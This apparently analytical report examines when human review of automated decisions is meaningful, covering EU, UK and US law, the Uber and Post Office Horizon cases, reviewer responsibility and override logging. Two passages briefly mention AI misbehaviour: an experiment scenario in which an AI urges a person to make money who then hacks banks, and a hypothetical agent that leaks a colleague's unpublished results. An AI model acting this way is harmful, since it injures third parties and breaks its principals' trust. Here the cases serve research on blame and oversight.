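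In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court noted a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

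The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law through a nominal human sign-off, because the test is how far the score determines the outcome. But the Court did not say how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers is clearly covered, while one that refuses 70% of them after reading their bank statements may not be.

### The Uber drivers

Dutch judges disagreed about whether Uber's human reviews of suspected fraud were real. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud. It told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only detected signs of fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two members of that team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human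 intervention.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A second reviewer improves a decision only if they might disagree with the first. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers had no personal contact with Uber, so the reviewers could not have heard an innocent explanation from them.

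The finding gave the drivers a right to information about how Uber had reached the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold it. Later that year the District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union puts the resulting penalties at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

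A separate complaint, from a French human rights association representing more than 170 drivers, led to a far larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, the French regulator announced in *Automated decisions* (2026). *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) describes software that suspended accounts over suspected fraud and permanently closed some over low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions.

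### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The GDPR test looks at what a person contributed to a decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not yet apply, instead sets out what a reviewer of a high-risk system must be able to do. Providers must design the system so that the reviewer can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
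- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply even when a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, as software that ranks job applicants generally does.

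A reviewer could have all five abilities in Article 14 and still accept every output, so the article is a poor test of whether review took place. However, a reviewer who cannot override the system has plainly not had a fair chance to review its outputs. Article 86 deals separately with the problem of reviewers who accept every output. It will entitle people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a significant decision about them, even if a human made it.

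### The United Kingdom

On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22, which the UK had inherited from the EU. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says the new articles largely remove the general prohibition on automated decisions.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B keeps strict limits on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

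A British employer that wrongly treats its rejections as human decisions therefore usually breaks the law by withholding these safeguards. An EU employer that makes the same mistake may not have been allowed to make those decisions at all.

Under Article 22D, ministers can specify in regulations whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that predates the new articles says that reviewers should weigh the recommendation and consider additional factors. If they routinely agree with the software and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

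British public officials also have an older, general duty to make reasonable enquiries before they decide. In a 1976 case about school reorganisation in Tameside, near Manchester, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". A benefits officer who stops a payment because of a score, without opening a file that contains the answer, may fail this test. However, judges usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the enquiries sufficient.

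Human review can't always make up for an authority's failure to examine its software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to discover whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The case concerned the equality duty on public bodies, which applies to the authority's process as well as the final decision.

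### Colorado and California

Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or public benefits. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

An applicant can rarely prove that a score affected a recruiter's thinking. The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 therefore shift the burden of proof to the employer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision. The rules presume that a software-generated rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed the output before or during that decision.

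An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

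If the rebuttal succeeds, the law's duties don't apply to the decision, so human review can still remove safeguards in Colorado. But the employer has to show that the review was real, which is reasonable because the employer controls the records. If the rebuttal fails, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation of the software's role within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. AI may not assist in that review.

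The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that the attorney general should narrow the presumption to match the statute. The objection has some force, because a reviewer can see a score without relying on it. In the university admissions experiment described earlier, showing officers a higher score had no clear effect on who got in. The presumption would still cover those officers, and the university would have to keep records to escape it.

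Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses get 60 days to correct a violation.

California has two separate sets of rules. Its privacy regulations, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover hiring by businesses above certain size thresholds. They don't apply to a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

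California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on software for these decisions. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the output, and employers may not use output that the person cannot corroborate. SmarterArticles reports that penalties go up to $500 per violation and that workers cannot sue.

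The reviewer's task became easier as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The version that passed lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output or other supporting information, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

Amazon's warehouse system counted the minutes a worker's scanner was idle. An Amazon lawyer wrote in 2018 that the system generated dismissals without input from supervisors, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. Under SB 947, a reviewer might check a warning against the same scanner's log and find an idle hour recorded there. If the scanner had been broken, the log would not show that, but the reviewer could probably find out by asking the worker.

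### A recruiter with two minutes

In this example, a recruiter at a private company sees a ranked list of applicants and has two minutes for each. The recruiter can open the CVs and is free to disagree with the ranking, but has never disagreed with it. The table shows how each test would probably apply if the laws are in force and cover the employer.

| Test | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
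| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated | The recruiter seems to have no real influence |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Unclear | The recruiter can override, but may lack time and training |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | No meaningful involvement | The decisions rest almost entirely on profiling |
| *Tameside* duty | Does not apply | The employer is private |
| Colorado rules | Presumption stands | There is little evidence of independent review |
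| California privacy rules | Human involvement doubtful | Authority alone is not enough |
| California SB 947 | Does not apply | The law does not cover hiring |

No regulator named here has set a minimum review time or number of overrides, so whether a review counts as real depends on the details of the case. Two minutes may be enough to check that a driver has the right licence, which settles some applications, but it is hardly enough to judge a ten-year career and a portfolio.

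The recruiter's perfect agreement with the ranking is stronger evidence against real review when there are more applications. If someone who really assessed each application would disagree with the ranking once in 50 times on average, they would have a 36% chance of no disagreements in the first 50. After 600 applications, the chance would be less than one in 100,000. The recruiter would then need an explanation other than chance, such as a ranking so good that a careful reader would almost never disagree with it. Unlike a log of clicks, notes on what the recruiter checked could support that explanation.

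Colorado counts a decision that goes against the software as evidence of real review. This is sensible if the employer only records what happens. But if recruiters learn that they need a few disagreements on file, they may reject some high scorers just to create them, which would harm good applicants and make the records useless as evidence.

The ranking may also decide some cases before the recruiter sees them. If 300 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 280, however carefully the recruiter reads the first 20 CVs. Article 22 would then probably cover the 280 rejections. They could still be lawful because, according to the European guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated means to produce a shortlist. But the employer would have to offer the unsuccessful applicants human intervention.

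### Is a right to a human decision worth having?

The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, thinks that tests like these protect the wrong thing. He considers the reasons for such a right, from making decisions accurate to protecting people's dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He would replace the general right with ways to involve people before, after and above the loop, and with other legal ways to frame and contest automated decision-making.

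There is a strong case that the right to human review is a poor way to improve accuracy. Most of the bail judges discussed earlier made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, and radiologists followed wrong suggestions. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it odd that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and forget that the combination has its own weaknesses.

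A nominal reviewer may be worse for an applicant's dignity than no reviewer. An applicant rejected by a machine alone at least knows that nobody considered the application. If a recruiter approves the rejection without reading the application, the applicant may wrongly believe that somebody considered it, and may also lose the right to ask for human review.

A defender can reply that these are failures of token review, which already doesn't count as human involvement under Article 22. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who could consult the original records, did correct many wrong scores. People also want more than accuracy on average. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that automated systems can overlook individual circumstances and reduce people to data. Someone with an unusual story has reason to want a person who can listen and act on it, even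 if this doesn't improve the average decision. Similarly, we would not abolish court hearings just because a study found that judges were equally accurate when they read only the file.

The Uber cases also show that the right can have practical force. Because the Court of Appeal refused to count symbolic reviews as human involvement, Uber had to explain its decisions. But the cases also support Adams-Prassl's argument, since the drivers had to go to court for an explanation that the law could have given them whether or not a human was involved.

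The better conclusion is that the law should stop using a reviewer's presence as a reason to withhold explanations and appeals. A person who depends on a decision needs both, whether a machine decided alone or a recruiter took two minutes to agree with it. The part of the right most worth keeping is the chance to have a decision reconsidered by someone who can change it, which fits Adams-Prassl's call for human involvement after the loop. Whoever reconsiders the decision also has to look at more than the original score, because a second recruiter with the same ranking and another two minutes would probably give the applicant the same answer.

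## Who is responsible when the reviewer cannot change the system

A benefits officer approves a payment that is too low because the software counted one of the claimant's two wages twice. The officer could have corrected the payment but could not change the software. When the claimant complains, the agency finds the officer's name on the decision. The officer has an obvious defence:

1. People are responsible for something only if they had enough control over it and knew, or ought to have known, what was happening.
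2. Reviewers do not control how the system works.
3. So reviewers are not responsible for the system's defects.

Most philosophers accept something like the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that they usually treat control and knowledge as separate conditions, and that a person must meet both to be responsible. An officer who had no control over the software therefore has an excuse for its defects, even if they knew about them.

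However, the conclusion excuses the officer only for the software counting wages twice. It does not excuse the officer for underpaying this claimant, because the officer could have overridden the output.

### What reviewers still control

Reviewers who can override the system control the outcome of a case. Those without an override can usually still report the fault. Either group can refuse to continue, though they may lose their jobs and change nothing for claimants.

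A report also gives the officer a little influence over the system. The officer can't make the agency fix the software, but can choose whether to file a report that has, say, a one in ten chance of leading to a repair.

Reviewers may not know how much influence they have. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The lecturer used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Reviewers in that position can reasonably put less effort into their reports, and some of the responsibility for the faults they don't report belongs to whoever didn't tell them whether their work mattered.

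### When ignorance is an excuse

The encyclopedia gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But he might have thought so only because he threw away the instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a benighting act, something a person does or fails to do that leaves them ignorant later.

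A reviewer who skips training on the software's known faults commits a benighting act, which is a blameworthy failure to learn something they later need to know. A reviewer whose employer never offered the training has not committed one. Managers can commit benighting acts too, so a manager who stops reading fault reports can't later use ignorance of the faults as an excuse.

Michael Zimmerman's argument challenges this way of assigning blame. If responsibility requires awareness, people are to blame for a benighting act, one that leaves them ignorant, only if they knew at the time that it was wrong. A reviewer who skipped the training without thinking about it would then have an excuse for skipping it too, as would most people who cause harm through ignorance.

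Many philosophers avoid this result by asking what a person could reasonably have foreseen, or by including what the person knew but wasn't thinking about at the time. For example, a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy still seems to be at fault. This standard also suits organisations better, because an investigator can find out what training and warnings a reviewer received but not what the reviewer was thinking.

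Under this standard, most reviewers have a good excuse for not recognising a defect, because each sees only a few of the affected cases. A manager who can compare the whole office's records has a much weaker excuse.

### Border searches and quasi-automation

An organisation can also formally assign someone a decision but leave them almost no control over it. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this quasi-automation. In one of his cases, a system combines airline passenger records with social media data to estimate how likely each passenger is to be a criminal, and a police officer then decides whom to search.

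The officer can in theory ignore the software, but an EU border guard has an average of only 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The police also use the searches to test the software. They need to know when it flagged people wrongly as well as when it flagged them correctly, so an officer who skipped a recommended search would spoil the test.

The law still treats each search as the officer's decision. Wagner reports that officers were personally liable for mistakes, while no legal framework made the software's developers liable for theirs. Some officers could help adjust the algorithm afterwards, so they had some authority over the system but little over the passenger in front of them, the reverse of the benefits officer's position.

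Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who knew about these searches, so the case shows how quasi-automation can arise but not how often officers follow the software.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Six concern the reviewer's time, qualifications, support, information, power to change the output, and need to adapt to the system. The seventh is liability, because the more of it a reviewer carries, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to carry it. Liability is a weak sign by itself, since surgeons carry a lot of it and also have a great deal of control. Heavy liability with little control is more suspicious, and he argues that the law should not allow this combination.

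### How much influence a setup allows

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* offers a more exact way to describe a reviewer's influence. It treats the designers' software as a program, *T*, that can stop and query the reviewer. The reviewer's answers make up a function, *f*, and the whole process is *T*<sup>*f*</sup>.

A question is "real" if different answers can lead to different outputs. The paper distinguishes three setups by the number of real questions and illustrates them with a route planner.

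| Setup | Real questions | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Accept or reject a single route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one | Influence the destination, timing and stops as the plan develops |

In trivial monitoring, *T*<sup>*f*</sup> produces the same output whatever *f* is, unless the person stops it. A benefits officer who can only approve or halt a payment is doing trivial monitoring, while one who can enter a different amount has an endpoint action. Even in an involved interaction, the person only answers *T*'s queries, and the designers decide how *T* uses the answers.

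The model can show that a reviewer had no influence, but not that they had enough. An officer with an override button but only two seconds to use it has an endpoint action, even though they can do little more than click "approve". The paper therefore also covers practical failures, such as too little time or a confusing screen.

The paper argues that there is an unavoidable trade-off when software asks more questions, because we can see more of how it reached a decision but find it harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. "Unavoidable" seems too strong for software that always gives the same output for the same inputs. If it asked an officer 20 yes-or-no questions and kept the answers, there would be more than a million possible sets of answers, but an investigator could rerun the case 20 times, changing one answer each time, to see which ones mattered. This would miss some effects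 that depend on several answers together, but it would often be enough to show whether the officer could have prevented the error.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can absorb the blame for failures over which they had only limited control, which protects the technology at their expense. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

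Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve opened correctly but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

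Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but they were acting on misleading information from instruments somebody else had designed. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* recounts that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified them for most of that time. It warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before the crash. Studies cited by Wagner suggest that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control of a self-driving car and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately, so the warning came too late to be of use.

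The operator was also supposed to be watching the road, but had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Criminal liability fell on the operator and not on Uber. The operator was probably at fault for looking away, even though Uber was also at fault for relying on someone to stay alert through 19 minutes without having to intervene.

### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that observers focus on whoever acted last. In one part of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks. In another version, the roles were reversed. Participants put more blame on whichever of the two did the hacking. A reviewer who approves an output is often the last person to act before it takes effect, so observers may blame them for the same reason.

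*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments in which 780 people read about an AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who then died. Participants blamed the nurse about equally whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only step in when necessary.

The second experiment also varied how well the system was designed. In the better version, the system responded to the reasons people would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. Participants who read about the worse version blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more but did not blame the nurse any less. The effects were fairly small, explaining about 2% of the variation in blame for the IT staff and 3% for the board.

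People therefore don't seem to treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. A reviewer who proves that managers bought a bad system may get the managers blamed and still be blamed too.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how much responsibility reviewers themselves feel. Their 274 participants watched a delivery drone on video and had to rescue it from ten critical situations. Six possible actions appeared each time, but an AI system let some participants choose from only four, two or one. The system left the correct action available in the first nine situations, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

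Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

Another possible explanation is that people with more options felt responsible because they were thinking of earlier crashes they had caused. Participants with one action made fewer mistakes in the first nine situations, while the other groups performed about equally well. If people with more options were instead thinking of the last crash, they felt responsible for something they could not have prevented. The abstract also reports no change in how responsible participants held the AI, but the results section includes a significant difference between people with one option and people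 with six.

If the sense of responsibility depends on having options, an employer could easily create it by adding a second button that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, the Post Office made subpostmasters pay for false losses created by its software. Subpostmasters are mostly self-employed and run local branches. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. At the end of each trading period, they counted the branch's cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If the branch had less than Horizon showed, there was a shortfall.

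Subpostmasters could see reports of their own transactions, but not Horizon's code or Fujitsu's log of known errors. They could not record a dispute in Horizon. To start the next trading period, they had to pay any shortfall or choose "settle centrally", which the Post Office treated as accepting a debt. To object, they then had to phone a helpline. Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

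The older standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for all losses caused by their assistants. In practice, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters pay any shortfall shown on the screen unless they could explain it. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the helpline 91 times about shortfalls. The Post Office sued, and in 2007 the High Court ordered Castleton to pay about £26,000. The legal costs came to another £321,000, and Castleton went bankrupt.

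The Post Office and other prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people, many for theft or false accounting, and some went to prison.

Alan Bates and other subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in March 2019 the High Court rejected the Post Office's reading of the contract. It ruled that a shortfall in Horizon was not necessarily a real loss, and that under the older contract the Post Office had to prove both the loss and the subpostmaster's fault. In December the court found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

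The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could produce errors. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Subpostmasters controlled their cash, their staff and what they entered, and some shortfalls must have come from ordinary mistakes. A contract that made them pay for their own carelessness was therefore not absurd. The injustice came from treating Horizon's figure as proof, which left people who couldn't inspect the system to prove it wrong. An organisation that wants a reviewer to pay for an error should have to show that the reviewer caused it, because the organisation and its supplier hold the evidence.

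### Many hands

The Horizon scandal involved programmers, helpline staff, managers, investigators and lawyers. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, describes the general difficulty, known as the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem of many hands more strictly, as a situation in which a collective can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses their book in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*.

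The double-counted wage might have come about in the following way. An analyst assumed that claimants had one employer, as most do. A programmer followed the analyst's specification. A tester used 100 typical claims, none from someone with two jobs. A manager saw the good test results and approved the software, and the officer then approved the payment.

If the analyst had ignored a warning about people with two jobs, the analyst would be to blame, and better records would help an investigator identify them. But everyone may have acted reasonably given what they knew. The agency could still be responsible, because it could have arranged for somebody to test unusual claims. Many legal systems already hold a company liable in its own right, in addition to holding its individual members liable.

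Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that we can't attribute responsibility to a single actor. They discuss a boy with a hand-washing compulsion whose therapists offer him a wristband that detects stress. The therapists depend on technicians, the boy's parents and sensor data that they barely understand. Kropp and Renner argue that responsibility arises from the relations between these people and devices.

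This describes the boy's treatment well, but it would do little to help an underpaid claimant who needs to know whom to ask for the money. Kropp and Renner also observe that responsibility becomes more fragmented when the participants know little about one another's work, which is a reason to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a way to oversee AI agents without checking every action. In their example, a researcher's agent handles dozens of emails an hour, too many for the researcher to check, so the researcher sets rules in advance, inspects the logs later and revises the rules. If the agent reveals a colleague's unpublished results, then under what Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, the researcher owes the colleague an explanation because the researcher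 had the opportunity to take precautions. This holds even if the rules were sensible and the researcher was not at fault.

In a benefits agency, the officer who checks payments usually didn't set the terms on which the software runs. Baum and colleagues' idea would require the people who set those terms to explain the software's errors, and the agency couldn't avoid this by pointing to the officer's approval.

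Compensation is a separate question, because the shares have to add up to the claimant's loss. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* suggests learning from British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos at several employers, and nobody could tell which exposure was to blame. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. But victims could then lose part of their compensation if one employer had gone bankrupt, and Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that they could recover the full amount from any liable employer. A similar rule would let the underpaid claimant collect everything from the agency and leave the agency to recover the software company's share.

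### Germany's duty to object

German law gives officials a way to pass responsibility for an order up to their superiors. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act, set out in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bundesbeamtengesetz (BBG)* (2009) as amended in July 2024, begins by making officials fully and personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must then:

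1. raise the concern with their immediate superior without delay
2. go to the next superior up if the first one upholds the order and the doubts remain
3. carry out the order if the higher superior confirms it.

Confirmation releases the official from responsibility, and the official can demand that the confirmation be in writing. If imminent danger leaves no time to ask the higher superior, the immediate superior can insist that the official act at once, and the official is released in the same way.

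Officials are still responsible if what they have been told to do violates human dignity, or if it is a criminal or regulatory offence and they can recognise that it is.

The procedure could have helped someone like Colleen Taylor, the Australian officer who warned the head of her department about Robodebt. A superior would have had to withdraw the order or confirm it, and a written confirmation would have shown who took responsibility. Leaving her email unanswered would not have been enough, because an official is released from responsibility only when the order is confirmed.

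The rule does not fit software defaults well. The Act defines a superior as someone who may give official orders, and software has no such authority. If the agency has told its staff to accept the software's outputs, that instruction is an order, and officials can object to it. But if the screen shows a proposed amount and nobody has ordered staff to accept it, a superior has no order to confirm. Under the wording of section 63, an official who approves the amount remains fully responsible for its lawfulness. That official could be worse off than a colleague who knowingly follows an unlawful order after a superior has confirmed it.

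An official can solve this problem by asking their superior, "Should I keep approving these payments?" If the superior says yes, the official now has an order they can object to.

Section 63 covers doubts about lawfulness, so it will usually apply to a wrong benefit payment, because the law sets the amount. It is less useful when software makes poor but lawful predictions, and it doesn't apply to private employers. Under section 75, federal officials have to compensate the state only if they breach their duties intentionally or through gross negligence. They would therefore not have to pay for an ordinary mistake, whereas the subpostmasters' contract made them liable for carelessness and error.

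### Four reviewers

Suppose a software company, the provider, sells the benefits system to an agency, the deployer, and the software counts some wages twice. A manager runs the team that checks payments. The table shows what each party would be responsible for in four cases, each with a different reviewer. In every case, the agency also owes the claimant the missing money.

| Reviewer | The reviewer | The manager | The deployer | The provider |
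|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot override | Reporting errors they notice | Presenting the check as real | Creating a post without power | The defect and any missing override |
| Has no time | Using the available time well | The workload | Too few staff | The defect |
| Knew and stayed silent | Errors knowingly approved, and some later ones | Any pressure to keep quiet | Relying on one person to speak up | The defect |
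| Reported and was overruled | Cases they can still correct | The decision to carry on | Having no further route for the report | The defect, and inaction if told |

The provider would bear less of the responsibility if the agency had supplied a wrong specification or ignored an instruction not to use the software for people with two jobs.

A reviewer who cannot override an output has the strongest excuse for approving a wrong one. If a payment is too low and they can only approve or stop it, approving it could be kinder, because stopping it may leave the claimant with nothing. They should still report the error if they notice it. They would also be at fault if they signed a statement that the amount was correct when they knew it wasn't, because they control what they sign.

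The power to override a decision makes little difference if the reviewer has no time to use it. If a reviewer can properly check only 35 of the 120 cases in a shift, the reviewer is responsible for choosing those 35 sensibly, and the manager who set the workload is responsible for the other 85. The reviewer bears some responsibility for those 85 too if they wasted the time they had or recorded all 120 as fully checked, since a false record makes it harder for the manager to see that the workload was impossible.

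The reviewer who knew about the defect and did not report it meets the knowledge condition. They are clearly responsible for any underpayment they recognised and approved when they could have corrected it. Their responsibility for other reviewers' cases is harder to judge, because reporting the defect might not have got it fixed. They bear some responsibility for the continuing harm, but much less than someone who could have stopped it with one instruction.

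Fear of reprisal can reduce the reviewer's blame further and add to the manager's. The agency also shares the blame if it had no other check that could find the defect, such as sampling payments to people with two jobs.

The reviewer who reported the defect has done what they could about the system. Suppose the manager replies that repairs are too expensive and tells the reviewer to keep approving the payments. The manager then knows about the harm and has chosen to let it continue, so the manager bears most of the blame. If the manager passed the report on and the provider ignored it, the provider bears much of that blame instead.

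The reviewer should still correct the cases they can. If the manager forbids even that, section 63 would release a German federal official from legal responsibility once a higher superior had confirmed the order, unless one of the exceptions applied. The reviewer would still bear some moral responsibility, because someone who keeps approving payments that they know will leave people unable to buy food takes part in the harm, even under a signed order. But the order still matters morally, because the reviewer might lose their job by refusing while a colleague approves the same payments the next morning. We can reasonably ask the reviewer to take the report to someone more senior or to a regulator before we ask them to resign.

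## How to set up review so that errors lead to repair

In the office of 50 reviewers described earlier, the software gives wrong outputs for ten of the 20 people with two employers each week. Reviewers override six of them, and those six people get the right payment. The defect will continue until somebody who can change the software learns about the overrides. An agency can arrange this in six steps:

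1. The reviewer records the override and the reason for it.
2. Someone groups similar overrides and reports.
3. A person with authority over the system investigates.
4. That person halts or repairs the faulty part.
5. The agency finds earlier cases with the same defect and corrects them.
6. Someone tells the reviewers what happened.

Much of the evidence on the first three steps comes from hospitals, where patient-record software interrupts doctors and nurses with alerts, such as drug warnings, and logs each override.

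### Recording and grouping overrides

A log is of little use if the reasons in it are blank or meaningless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override" from a menu, which doesn't explain what was wrong with the alert. They typed their own reason in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

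The comments reviewers write when they override an alert can reveal that the alert is faulty. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that a student researcher at the American hospital group Partners HealthCare noticed some odd comments while reading through overrides, which led the group to discover five faulty alerts. Aaron, McEvoy, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then tested whether comments could reveal such faults systematically. They read samples of comments on 120 alert rules and judged 62 of the rules to be broken.

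*Cranky comments* also tested three ways of ranking the rules automatically. Ranking by number of comments put only eight broken rules in the top 20, fewer than the ten or so that a random choice would have found. A search for irritated words put 16 broken rules in the top 20, and a machine-learning classifier put 17. The paper concludes that even an organisation with little money could use the word search.

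In the benefits office, a reviewer could write "one wage counted twice" in a few seconds, and the software could automatically record the person's number of employers and its own version number. After one week, the log would show six overrides among the 20 people with two employers and about 18 among the other 1,980. A gap that large is very unlikely to be a coincidence, even if someone compares thousands of groups to find it.

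A group can have many overrides without having a defect. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic, another American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides between January and June 2023. Staff had overridden eight of the eleven at a steady rate, and an expert panel traced four of those eight to regulatory requirements. For example, nurses had to see a discharge-planning reminder whether or not they found it useful. The panel blamed design for three others, including one that asked doctors to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished the list.

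### Investigating and repairing the defect

In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for a Mayo Clinic alert that warns staff when a patient with an infection is not under the right isolation precautions. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. A second group, which included clinicians and managers, found several causes. One was that the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. A programmer working alone could have studied the code for a long time without finding the problem.

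While someone investigates the double-counted wages, staff could calculate payments by hand for people with two employers. Twenty such payments a week, at 12 minutes each, would take four hours. Halting the system and calculating all 2,000 payments by hand would take 400 hours, so it makes sense only if nobody knows which payments are affected and the errors do serious harm.

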